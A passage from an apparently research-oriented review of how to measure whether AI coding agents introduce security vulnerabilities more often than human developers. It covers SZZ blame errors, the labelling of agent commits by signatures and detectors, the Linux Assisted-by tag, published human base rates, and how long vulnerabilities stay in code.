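"Precision" here means precision on the human commits. Recall drops out of the formula, so a method that misses many vulnerabilities but rarely picks the wrong commit is better for this purpose than one that finds more but often picks the wrong commit. With R-SZZ's precision of 0.66, the measured ratio would be 1.33. The same rule applies to ratios below 1. If agents were actually half as risky as people, the ratio measured with PyDriller would be about 0.8.

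A smaller measured difference is also harder to distinguish from chance. A study needs about five times as many blamed commits to tell a ratio of 1.2 from 1 as to tell 1.5 from 1. So when a study that relies on PyDriller finds no significant difference between agents and people, as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues mostly did for bugs, the result is weaker evidence of equal rates than it appears.

False blame is worse when it is unequal between agents and people, because it can show a difference where none exists. Suppose both introduced vulnerabilities in 0.4% of commits, but tracing also wrongly blamed 1.2% of agent commits and 0.6% of human commits. The measured rates would be 1.6% and 1.0%, so agents would appear to introduce vulnerabilities 1.6 times as often.

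### Errors that depend on who wrote the code

Neither accuracy test can show whether the errors are equal for human and agent code, because the fixes they use predate the wide use of coding agents. The fixes in the first test end in April 2020 and those in the second in November 2022. The published precision and recall are therefore for human code, and a researcher who applies them to agents is guessing that they still hold.

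**Larger commits are blamed more often.** When a fix includes unrelated changes, SZZ is, all else being equal, ten times as likely to wrongly blame a commit that last touched 200 lines of the file as one that last touched 20. *We blamed 112,000 commits to find out If AI-written code is buggier*, a blog post by swatiahuja about bugs in 28 repositories, reports that a commit's size was the strongest single predictor of whether SZZ blamed it.

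Not every agent makes larger changes than humans, though. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that pull requests from Claude Code and Devin changed more lines than human ones, while those from GitHub Copilot changed fewer. When they pooled all five agents, the difference from humans was not significant, so the doubling in the example could be about right for one agent and quite wrong for another.

Adjusting for size, as swatiahuja did, corrects for the accidental hits. But it may also hide real vulnerabilities in any extra code that agents write, which is the same as the birthweight problem. A more direct test is to run the tracing on commits that people have confirmed to fix nothing. All the blame is then false, so the researcher can compare how much of it agents and humans each receive per commit.

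**B-SZZ can blame agents for old flaws in the lines they edit.** In an established project, most of the code predates agents, so agents overwrite human lines far more often than people overwrite agent lines. If an agent renames a variable in a vulnerable line from 2015, B-SZZ attributes the vulnerability to the agent. V-SZZ tends to make the opposite error. If an agent makes a safe line vulnerable with a small edit, V-SZZ may trace past that edit and blame the person who wrote the original line. A researcher can run both and, if the ratio changes a lot between them, manually check the cases where they disagree.

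**Some rules shield fix commits.** Some versions of SZZ refuse to blame a commit that is itself a bug fix, although a fix can easily introduce a new flaw. According to swatiahuja, agents do a disproportionate amount of fixing, so this rule protects them. Suppose that 40% of agent commits and 20% of human commits are fixes, and that all commits are equally risky. The rule then discards 40% of the agents' introducing commits and 20% of the humans', and the measured ratio is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 when it should be 1. (These shares are invented too.)

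The strength of the effect depends on which agents a study includes. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found that agents that show up in commits, such as Claude Code, mostly do maintenance, while those that show up in pull requests, such as Codex, mostly build new features. Swatiahuja reran every result with B-SZZ, which has no such rule. That is a sensible check, but if the two variants also differ in other ways, the cleanest test is to keep the same variant and switch off only this rule.

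Keyword searches for fixes depend on how people write commit messages. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues treated a commit as a fix if its message contained a word such as "bug", "crash", "fix" or "resolve". Such searches are often wrong. Herbold and colleagues, cited by Lyu and colleagues, found that half of the fixes SZZ identified were not bug fixes, mostly because developers had mislabelled the issues. SZZ also missed about a fifth of the real fixes.

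The search can favour one group even though it depends on who wrote the fix rather than who introduced the flaw, because the two are often related. A developer who builds a feature with an agent may well ask the same agent to repair it. Bock and colleagues note that language models can write accurate, standardised commit messages. If agents reliably write "fix" when they fix something and people write "oops" or "try again", the search will find more of the flaws that agents both introduced and repaired, and agents will look worse. Agents might also write "fix" when they correct a typo, which would add false blame.

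To test this, a researcher can draw equal random samples of agent and human commits, identify the fixes by hand, and count how many of them the keywords catch in each sample. For vulnerabilities, it is better to start from the fix commits that advisories link to, because a person has usually confirmed that the vulnerability existed. Links to a bug tracker are less useful, because only 11% of the fixes that Rosa and colleagues collected referred to an issue that could be found online.

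A language model used to judge whether a commit introduced a vulnerability may be more likely to blame the commit if a co-author line names an agent, or more likely to miss vulnerabilities in code that resembles its own. Removing names and signatures before the model reads the commit addresses the first problem but leaves the style of the code. Researchers can test for the effect of signatures by showing the model the same commit with and without an agent's signature and counting how often the verdict changes. To test for the effect of style, they need commits from both agents and humans for which people have already established whether each one introduced a vulnerability.

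Hand-checking helps with all these errors, provided that the checkers don't know who wrote each commit. The researcher takes equally large random samples of blamed commits from humans and agents, works out the precision of each sample, and multiplies each group's measured rate by its precision. In the example with double false blame, precision is 0.39 for humans and 0.32 for agents, so the correction brings the ratio back from 1.8 to 1.5.

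The gap in precision is small, so the samples have to be fairly large. With 200 commits checked from each side, the uncertainty from the checking alone would put the corrected ratio anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.0. The correction also assumes that recall is the same for agents and people. Checking blamed commits can't test that, because the sample doesn't include the commits that the tracing missed. To measure recall, researchers need fixes whose developers named the introducing commit, as in Linux, and enough of those named commits have to come from agents.

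## How commits are labelled as written by an agent or a human

After tracing a vulnerability to the commit that introduced it, researchers have to decide whether an agent or a person wrote that commit. Git takes the author's name and email address from the user's settings and has no field for the tools involved. Researchers therefore search for signatures that agents leave, and most treat every commit without one as human.

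### The traces agents leave

A signed commit might look like this (the developer is invented):

```
Author: Maria Lopez <maria@example.com>

Reject file names that point outside the folder

Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The last line is a trailer, a labelled line at the end of a commit message. Git lists Lopez as the author, and only the trailer shows that Claude Code took part. Other agents commit under their own accounts or add a suffix to the developer's name.

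For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Arsham Khosravani and Audris Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories for four types of trace. They then checked samples of the matches by hand to see what share were genuine.

| Trace | Example | Genuine matches |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account as author | `devin-ai-integration` | 100% |
| Line in the commit message | `Generated by Replit` | 75% in 2025 data, 91% in 2026 data |
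| Suffix on the author's name | `(aider)` | 79% in 2025 data, 87% in 2026 data |
| Configuration file in the project | `CLAUDE.md` | 92% |

Some false matches come from people named Claude. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Agents on the Patch Path*, where they searched for agent traces in the fix commits that advisories link to. They discarded 29 of 498 advisories because a person's name matched an agent's.

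A configuration file, which gives an agent standing instructions for a project, shows that somebody set the agent up but not which commits the agent wrote. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude configuration files in 21,078 projects, and 36% of those projects had no commit with a Claude signature in the same data.

The branch name of a pull request can also show that an agent was used. Each pull request comes from a branch, a named line of work kept separate from the main code, and some agents start their branch names with a fixed prefix. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found repositories that used Codex, Copilot and Cursor by looking for branch names that start with `codex/`, `copilot/` or `cursor/`.

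### Why many agent changes leave no trace

An agent's signature on a commit depends on the tool's settings. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. In Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, the default for crediting Copilot as co-author changed in three consecutive releases. A jump in the number of commits crediting Copilot could therefore come from a new default rather than more use.

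Squash merges can remove other signatures, because the combined commit may name only the person who opened or merged the pull request. Khosravani and Mockus think this is why Codex, which works mostly through pull requests, rarely appears in commit histories.

Researchers who look for only one type of trace can miss commits that still carry an agent's signature. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits by Claude Code's bot account in data up to autumn 2025. When they also searched commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, about 30 times as many. That total is a minimum, because it leaves out commits by users who switched the signature off.

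### Commits and pull requests show different agents

Many studies of agents start from pull requests, and a large share of those use the AIDev dataset. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 GitHub repositories. It also provides a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests, with their reviews and commits, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (user bookmarks). AIDev identifies the agents by their bot accounts, by labels their platforms add to pull requests, and by data in the commits.

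Khosravani and Mockus set AIDev's counts beside their own.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found by signature |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The columns cover different periods, and a pull request can hold many commits, so the ranking matters more than the size of the numbers. Codex makes up 87% of the pull requests but almost none of the commits. Khosravani and Mockus also compared repositories over the same period for Claude Code, and AIDev did not include 79% of those where they had found signed Claude Code commits. Devin is an exception, since the commit search also found most of its AIDev repositories.

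The zero for Cursor may partly depend on which signatures they looked for. Horikawa and colleagues, who searched a later period, found 1,160 Cursor commits under an account called `cursoragent`.

A result pooled over all of AIDev therefore mostly reflects Codex as it was before August 2025, when these pull requests end. The smaller set is a little more balanced. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which uses that set to study security-related pull requests, counts 21,799 pull requests from Codex (65%) in it and only 459 from Claude Code. By contrast, Horikawa and colleagues left Codex out of their study of signed commits because their rules could not identify its commits.

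The tilt towards features in pull requests and maintenance in commits is fairly large. In AIDev, 43% of agent pull requests add features, compared with 29% of human ones. The tilt might just mean that Codex users and Claude Code users want different things, so Khosravani and Mockus looked at Devin, which is common in both the pull request and commit data. Features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits.

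They conclude that the way people deploy an agent matters more than which agent it is. The units may also matter, because a pull request that adds one feature can contain several commits labelled "fix". Either way, the choice of channel can change the measured risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that 0.8% of feature changes and 0.4% of all other changes introduce vulnerabilities. With Devin's mix of work, its rate would be 0.58% in pull requests and 0.48% in commits, so the same agent would look a fifth riskier in a study of pull requests than in a study of commits.

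Comparing agents and people on the same kind of work removes much of this difference, but it still leaves out the agents that a channel misses. A study that uses one channel should therefore name the agents it covers and not generalise to "AI agents".

### Recognising agents without signatures

If agent code looked different from human code, researchers could label unsigned commits by their content. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 repositories. They removed known signatures from agent commits and trained several detectors to distinguish these commits from human ones. They then tested the detectors on repositories not used in training.

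Their best detector on the full test set uses the words in the commit message and the changed code, and it reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.859. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But only 33% of the commits it flagged as agent work had an agent label.

The reason is that agents signed only 5.9% of the commits in the test. Out of every 10,000 commits, the detector's results work out roughly like this:

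| | Flagged as agent | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| Human commits | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |

The detector flags half of the agent commits and only 6% of the human ones, which is a real ability to tell them apart. But there are 16 times as many human commits, and 6% of a large group outnumbers half of a small one. In general:

precision = (recall × agent share) / (recall × agent share + false alarm rate × human share)

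The AUC doesn't depend on the agent share, because it compares one agent commit with one human commit. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the same detector would have a precision of about 89%. A paper that reports only the AUC, or tests only on balanced data, can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it would be in a real project.

Some of the 590 apparent false alarms may be correct, since the human group includes agent commits whose authors removed the signature. If 5% of the "human" commits were unsigned agent work, and the detector caught half of those too, its true precision would be about 60%. Horikawa and colleagues plan to check the high-scoring human commits by hand.

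The detectors mostly identify agent commits by their long messages. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words and the median human one has 10. Using only the messages gave the same AUC as using messages and code together, while using only the code gave 0.716. The best detector's AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600 when Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code and human commits with messages and changes of similar size.

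A habit like this can change with the next release, and other agents may not share it. A detector trained without Claude Code commits had an AUC of 0.524 on them, barely better than guessing. Another detector was trained once, in June 2025. Its AUC on Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then rose to 0.78 in August 2026. Researchers studying trends could mistake such swings for changes in how much people use agents.

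Labelling commits this way would also distort a comparison of risk. With the earlier rates of 0.4% for people and 0.6% for agents, the true ratio is 1.5, but the measured ratio would be about 1.15 because two thirds of the flagged group in the table above are human commits. Those human commits would also tend to be large, and SZZ identifies large commits as the source of a vulnerability more often, whether or not they introduced it.

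### What unlabelled agent work does to the ratio

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes the human group in the first version of AIDev as 6,628 pull requests from the same popular repositories as the agent ones, excluding those known to be by agents. Horikawa and colleagues cite a later check by Taher Ghaleb, who found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% of 6,618 AIDev pull requests labelled human. The real share of agent work is probably higher, because the check could only find pull requests that still had an identifier.

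Suppose that 20% of the "human" commits are unlabelled agent work, and that the true rates are again 0.4% for people and 0.6% for agents. The measured human rate becomes

0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 0.6% = 0.44%

and the ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.6 / 0.44 = 1.36. If c is the share of agent work in the human group:

measured ratio = true ratio / (1 + c × (true ratio − 1))

This error moves the measured ratio towards 1, whether the true ratio is higher or lower. False blame in SZZ has the same effect when it is equally common for agent and human commits. The two errors add up, so a study with both could easily miss a real difference.

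The amount of agent work in the human group depends on how common agents are and how many signatures survive. The table below assumes that signatures identify half of all agent commits and that the true ratio is 1.5.

| Agents' true share of commits | Agent work in the "human" group | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1.48 |
| 25% | 14% | 1.40 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.29 |
| 80% | 67% | 1.13 |

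If signatures miss half of the agent-written commits, the comparison hardly suffers when agents write few of the commits, but it gets worse as their share grows. In projects with at least one signed AI commit, Khosravani and Mockus found that the share of commits with an AI signature rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, so this problem is likely to be larger in newer data.

The formula assumes that unsigned agent commits are as risky as signed ones, which may be wrong. Developers who remove the signature might review the code carefully and think of it as their own, or they might be hiding work they never read. If unsigned agent commits introduced vulnerabilities 1.5% of the time, the human group's rate would be 0.62%, and signed agent commits would look slightly safer than human ones.

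Mislabelling human commits as agent commits matters less at the error rates found in the hand checks. If 10% of the commits labelled "agent" were really human, the measured ratio of agent to human vulnerability rates would fall from 1.5 to 1.45.

### Commits that people and agents wrote together

Often neither label fits a commit exactly. Khosravani and Mockus judged that 7 of 146 correctly detected message signatures (4.8%) were on commits that a person wrote and an agent only co-signed. They relied mainly on the commit message, which rarely shows how closely a person directed the work.

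Two studies that Horikawa and colleagues cite give some idea of how much people contribute. In one, 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests were changed further, including to fix bugs and follow the project's conventions. In the other, people guided the agent more often than they edited its code themselves. Git usually has no record of this guidance, though edits may appear as separate commits.

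If a person adds a vulnerable line to an agent's pull request, a study that labels whole pull requests attributes the vulnerability to the agent, while one that labels individual commits attributes it to the person. A squash merge combines the pull request's commits into one, so afterwards only the pull request as a whole can be labelled.

A developer may also ask an agent to repair a flaw and then commit the result under their own name, so any new vulnerability in the repair is counted as human-written. When an agent does sign a fix, the signature shows only who repaired the flaw. Segal and colleagues found 448 advisories with an agent credited in a fix commit, but the agents may not have introduced any of those vulnerabilities.

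Sometimes nobody can determine whether an agent or a human wrote a commit. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that added 8,770 lines and changed 95 files. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI tools had only provided autocompletion. None of its commits had an agent's signature, so researchers who rely on signatures would label them as human-written.

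### The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag

Requiring developers to disclose AI use would avoid much of this guesswork, and Linux has tried such a rule. Linux 7.0 came with a policy that patches made with AI help should carry an `Assisted-by` trailer, as It's FOSS reported in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding the `Signed-off-by` line, which a person uses to certify that they have the right to submit the code.

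This looked promising for measuring risk because Linux developers already name the commit that introduced the bug in many of their fixes. If disclosure had also been reliable, researchers could have compared assisted and unassisted commits without using SZZ or searching for signatures.

Some developers wanted the tag for much the same reason. In *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025), Steve Rostedt suggests that the tag could reveal patterns of bugs from a particular tool. In July 2026, Corbet recalled that one purpose of the tag was to find affected commits if a model turned out to be prone to certain security issues, though he was not sure it would ever be useful. Kernel developer Mark Brown doubted that the differences reviewers saw came from the tools rather than the skill of the people using them.

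The Linux kernel's tag for AI-assisted commits had to name the model, and critics said this turned the project's history into free advertising. Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, merged that change in August, according to the kernel's commit log. Researchers can no longer use the tag to compare models.

The label also covers very different amounts of help. One developer on the kernel mailing list asked where the threshold lay, with examples ranging from a patch an LLM wrote in one go to one a person had carefully reviewed. Another reply pointed out that maintainers can't enforce the rule, because a contributor can deny having used AI.

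In October 2026, Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the original policy, proposed removing the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3 had the tag, though developers believe AI use is much more widespread. Some contributors don't know about the rule and others ignore it. If 30% of all the commits were AI-assisted, 22% of the untagged ones would be too, close to the 20% in the example above.

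The missing tags are unlikely to be spread evenly. Jakub Kicinski, one of the maintainers of the kernel's networking code, said he automatically strips the tags from patches. Networking code handles data from untrusted sources, so a flaw there is more likely to be a vulnerability. If AI-assisted commits in such code count as human, the human group will look riskier than it is.

Levin's change had not been merged by 16 October. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), the kernel's maintainers discussed a plan under which contributors would instead describe their use of AI in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers would still see the description, but cover letters usually stay out of the Git history, so researchers would have to find each one in the mailing-list archives and match it to its commits.

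## How often human developers introduce vulnerabilities

Published figures for the share of human developers' commits that introduce vulnerabilities range from about 0.1% to almost 6%. An agent that introduced vulnerabilities in 1% of its commits would look nine times as risky as human developers by the lowest figure and a sixth as risky by the highest.

### How researchers obtained the rates

Most of the per-commit rates come from tracing CVEs back to the commits that introduced them. Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013) did this by hand for 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache HTTP Server in *When a Patch Goes Bad*. Perl, Dechand and colleagues (2015) automated the work for 66 C and C++ projects in *VCCFinder*. They collected CVEs with a known fix commit, ran git blame on the lines each fix deleted and on the lines around any code it added, and picked the commit that came up most often.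 From 718 CVEs, they identified 640 commits that introduced vulnerabilities, or 0.37% of 170,860 commits. They checked 96 of the 640 by hand and found that three were wrong.

Riom, Sawadogo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the VCCFinder approach for the identification of vulnerability-contributing commits*, tried to replicate this work. Perl's team sent them a larger dataset. After they dropped the commits that changed no C or C++ file, 723 of the 350,861 commits left (0.21%) were ones that introduced vulnerabilities.

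Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues covered many programming languages in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*. They took every CVE in the US government's vulnerability database as of November 2020 and kept the 3,663 with a usable link to a fix commit on GitHub. Their tracing method resembles Perl's, but they kept every commit that git blame returned because they think several commits can create a vulnerability together. They found 12,256 of these commits in 1,096 projects. The projects average 10,214 commits each, so about 0.11% of all commits were traced to a vulnerability.

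The highest figure comes from *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025), which labelled almost the whole history, up to September 2024, of the Linux kernel and FFmpeg, a program that converts audio and video. It found that 5.8% of FFmpeg commits introduced vulnerabilities, compared with 0.46% of Linux commits. It identified these commits with the V-SZZ algorithm for FFmpeg and the developers' "Fixes:" tags for Linux.

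Code reviews provide a rate that doesn't depend on tracing. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) reports 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects, or 0.15%. Reviewers may have stopped many of these before they reached users.

The main source for rates per line is GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021). GitHub ran its scanner, CodeQL, on each commit to several thousand popular projects over five years. A line written in 2020 was about as likely to add a security alert as one written in 2016. The analysis gives the trend but not the rate itself.

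The commits in Perl's data added about 72 lines on average, or some 12 million lines in total. Roughly one commit introduced a traced vulnerability for every 19,000 lines added.

| Source | Population | Period | Method | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perl and colleagues | 66 C and C++ projects | To 2014 | Blame from CVE fixes | The most-blamed commit for each CVE | 0.37% of commits |
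| Perl and colleagues | The same | To 2014 | The same | The same | About 1 per 19,000 added lines (derived) |
| Riom and colleagues | 38 C and C++ projects | Not given | Labels supplied by Perl's team | The same | 0.21% of code commits |
| Iannone and colleagues | 1,096 projects, many languages | To November 2020 | Blame from CVE fixes | Every contributing commit | 0.11% of commits (derived) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | FFmpeg | To September 2024 | V-SZZ from security fixes | Introducing commits | 5.8% of C/C++ commits |
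| Nguyen and colleagues | Linux kernel | To September 2024 | Developers' tags on security fixes | Introducing commits | 0.46% of C/C++ commits |
| *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* | 10 open-source projects | Published 2014 | Analysis of code reviews | Vulnerable changes under review | 0.15% of review requests |
| GitHub | Several thousand popular projects | 2016 to 2020 | CodeQL on each commit | Scanner alerts | Flat per line, no figure given |

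### Why the rates differ

The widest gap in the table is between FFmpeg and Linux, both of which Nguyen's team studied. The gap comes mainly from the share of commits the team labelled as security fixes, which was 5.4% for FFmpeg and 0.4% for Linux. Tracing had little to do with it, because the team found about 1.1 introducing commits per security fix in both projects.

Part of that difference may be real, since FFmpeg reads media files that an attacker could have prepared. The labels may also contribute. Some of the fixes come from a dataset in which people judged whether a commit fixed a security flaw, so a fix could count without a CVE.

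The rules for assigning CVEs can also change. In February 2024 the Linux kernel project began assigning its own, on the principle that any fix for "a weakness or an unexpected result" should get one. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues analysed 6,464 CVEs issued since then in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), more than the 4,614 vulnerability-introducing commits that Nguyen's team found in the kernel's history. A researcher who recalculated the Linux rate from the newer CVEs would probably get a higher figure even if kernel developers were as careful as before, and some of the "vulnerabilities" would be ordinary bugs.

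Scanner warnings give much higher rates than traced CVEs, even on the same commits. Perl's team compared their results with Flawfinder, a scanner for C and C++, on 79,688 commits from 2011 to 2014. Flawfinder flagged 5,513 of them (6.9%), while tracing CVEs to commits identified 219 (0.27%). Flawfinder flagged only 53 of those 219. Some of its other warnings may point to vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, but an agent's scanner rate isn't comparable to a human rate based on CVEs.

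Researchers also disagree about how many commits to count per vulnerability. Iannone's team found an average of 4.7 contributing commits per CVE, with a median of 2. Counting only one per CVE would have made their rate at most 0.03%. A hand check of 376 links between a CVE and a commit found only 68% correct, so some of the extra commits are errors. In Linux, the problem is undercounting, because many CVEs trace to Linus Torvalds's 2005 import of the kernel's code into Git, a single commit that counts once however many vulnerabilities it contains.

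The denominators are not fully reliable. Perl's vulnerability-introducing commits come from projects that average 282,171 commits each, but the whole dataset has only 170,860, so it must leave out part of at least one project's history. If the missing commits are mostly harmless, 0.37% overstates the rate at which commits introduce vulnerabilities. The lower rate in the larger dataset is consistent with this.

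Nguyen's team excluded merges and commits that changed only comments, whitespace or files in other languages. Their rates would be about 4.4% for FFmpeg and 0.35% for Linux if they had counted all of the projects' commits. If agents write more documentation than people do, counting documentation commits would lower the agents' rate per commit more than people's, without making the agents' code any safer.

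Iannone's study included only projects with at least one CVE, so the average across all open-source projects could be lower. But the study also leaves out CVEs that have no link to a fix on GitHub while still counting those projects' commits, which lowers the measured rate.

Some vulnerabilities are deliberate. GitHub examined a random sample of 521 advisories and found that 17% concerned malicious code, mostly in JavaScript packages. A study that counts all advisories would include these in the human rate, although they don't reflect how carefully people write code.

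Recent commits often appear safer because people have had less time to find their flaws. In Perl, the rate is 0.46% for commits up to 2010 and 0.27% for those from 2011 to 2014. In FFmpeg, it falls from 8.8% in the oldest part of the dataset to 2.5% in the newest. In Linux, it rises from 0.43% to 0.58%, perhaps because of the new CVE policy.

Some datasets contain no usable base rate. The dataset of nine Java projects in *Just-in-Time Software Vulnerability Detection* has about one vulnerable commit per hundred safe ones, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, the researchers chose that ratio when they sampled the safe commits. Other datasets for training prediction tools contain only commits that introduce vulnerabilities and commits that fix them, in roughly equal numbers. Treating these as a sample of ordinary work would imply that people introduce a vulnerability in about half of their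 commits.

### What makes a human commit riskier

Commits that introduce vulnerabilities tend to add more code than other commits. In Perl's data, they added 306 lines on average, compared with 72 for other commits, while the difference in deleted lines was not significant. Some of this gap could arise because SZZ tends to attribute vulnerabilities to large commits. But the study of code reviews also found that larger changes were more likely to contain a vulnerability, and it did not have to trace flaws back to earlier commits because they were in the changes under review. Neither result shows that a line in a large commit is riskier than a line in a small one.

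Changes by less experienced contributors also appear to be riskier. In the review study, they were 1.8 to 24 times as likely to be vulnerable as changes by more experienced contributors. The more experienced contributors still wrote most of the vulnerable changes, presumably because they wrote most of the code.

Iannone's team found that newcomers made 43% of the commits that contributed to vulnerabilities and experts 40%, and that developers with a high workload made 59%. They don't report how many of all commits each group made, so these shares don't show how often each group's commits contributed to vulnerabilities.

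Perl's team found that developers whose commits introduced vulnerabilities had written 5% of their project's commits on average, compared with 15% for other developers. People who contribute less to a project may make more mistakes, but the commits that introduced vulnerabilities also came from larger projects, where nearly everyone's share is small. Those projects had 525 contributors on average, compared with 237 for other commits.

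Iannone's team used keywords in commit messages to sort the commits that contributed to vulnerabilities by type of change. About 37% fixed bugs, 31% added features, 28% made enhancements and 19% refactored code, with some commits in several groups. The team gives a rate only for refactoring commits, 0.07% of which contributed to a vulnerability, compared with 0.11% of all commits. The difference is uncertain because developers don't always describe refactoring in words that a keyword search can find.

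Shares and rates can also suggest different conclusions about new files. Almost half of the files changed in Iannone's contributing commits were new, yet the review study found that modified files were more likely than new ones to contain vulnerabilities. Both can be true if new files make up a large part of what developers submit.

Przymus and colleagues annotated over 30,000 Linux kernel commits, but only ones that introduced or fixed vulnerabilities, so their data can't show how often ordinary development introduces them. The median introducing commit added 56 lines, and the median fix added 4. Because security fixes are usually tiny, this difference doesn't show how introducing commits compare with ordinary kernel commits.

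Two of the researchers also read 23 of the commits that introduced vulnerabilities, most of them chosen at random from the large ones. Almost all either added a complete feature, such as a driver, or reorganised existing code. One added a file system of over 24,000 lines in 55 files. Another introduced a vulnerability into the display code while renaming variables. Most of the commits were competent work that had passed review, and the flaws appeared in unusual cases that are hard to test.

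The kernel's history isn't enough to determine whether review makes a difference. Maintainers review every patch, so there is no unreviewed group to compare with, and the vulnerabilities that reviewers caught never entered the history. Review may also be uneven. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews* (2021), a study of Google's Chromium OS, set out to test whether experienced authors' changes get less scrutiny and whether hasty reviews miss more flaws.

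### Which human rate to use

There is no single human base rate to compare agents with. If a researcher traced agent commits using the method Nguyen's team applied to FFmpeg and compared the result with Perl's 0.37%, agents as careful as FFmpeg's developers would look 15 times as risky as human developers. It is much safer to compare agents with human developers working on the same projects in the same period, using the same method for both.

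The published figures are still useful for narrower purposes. The Linux rate is a reasonable check on a new kernel study that also relies on developers' tags and defines vulnerabilities the same way. The 0.15% from code reviews is the closest match for a study of vulnerabilities in agents' pull requests before merging. Iannone's 0.11% covers the widest range of projects and can help researchers decide how much data they need. At that rate, about 11 of 10,000 human commits would introduce a vulnerability. If 11 of 10,000 agent commits also did, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from 0.43 to 2.3, too wide to rule out agents being half or twice as risky as humans. At FFmpeg's higher rate, the same comparison would give an interval of 0.89 to 1.12.

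A fair comparison also has to measure agents and people in the same unit and account for the size of their commits. For example, if agents' commits were three times as large as people's but equally risky per line, agents would look about three times as risky per commit.

Most of these figures predate coding agents, and the data from Perl, Iannone and GitHub also predate the wide use of AI code completion. Those datasets therefore contain practically no unlabelled AI work, which is increasingly hard to guarantee in newer data. But they cover older projects and tools, and people have had years to find the flaws in that code.

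Scanning code doesn't require waiting for someone to discover its vulnerabilities, and GitHub's flat trend suggests that the age of human code made little difference to alerts per line, at least up to 2020. A researcher could therefore use the same scanner version on human code from before 2021 and agent code from today. But the trend is an average over popular projects, so the researcher should first check that it holds in the projects under study.

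## The delay before vulnerabilities are discovered

Coding agents have committed code in large volumes only since 2025, so most of the vulnerabilities they introduced are probably still unknown. A raw comparison with older human code will therefore make agents look safer than they are. The size of this bias depends on how long vulnerabilities usually go unnoticed.

### How long vulnerabilities stay in the code

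Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated the lifetimes of 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 large C and C++ projects, from introduction to the last fix commit. They estimated when each vulnerability was introduced by averaging the dates of all the commits that git blame returned for its fix, weighted by how often each was returned. If two lines trace back to 2012 and one to 2018, the estimate is 2014. They used an average because the method Perl's team had used to identify the exact introducing commit was right only about 40% of the time when they tested it. A single estimate can be years off, but the errors mostly cancel out across many vulnerabilities. For 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known, the estimated average lifetime was only 117 days too long.

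In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) estimated a lower bound on how long vulnerabilities lasted in 682 projects. They dated each vulnerability to the newest commit that git blame returned, a method that Alexopoulos's team found gives dates almost a year too recent on average. Even so, a third of the vulnerabilities were more than three years old when they were fixed.

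Newer kernel figures depend heavily on what the researchers count. Przymus and colleagues' 2026 study of kernel CVEs counts a vulnerability once for each long-term version of Linux it affected, and measures the time until the fix reaches that version. The median time is 3.0 years in the newest of the six versions and 7.3 years in the oldest. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) used developers' tags to date kernel bugs in general, very few of which had a CVE number.

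| Source | What it covers | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Vulnerabilities in all 11 projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |
| The same | Chromium only | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| The same | Linux only | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| The same | OpenSSL only | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| The same | tcpdump only | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| Li and Paxson | Vulnerabilities in 682 projects, lower bound | Not given | 1.2 years (median of project medians) |
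| Przymus and colleagues | Linux vulnerabilities, once per affected version | Not given | 5.4 years |
| Qu | 123,696 Linux bugs | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |

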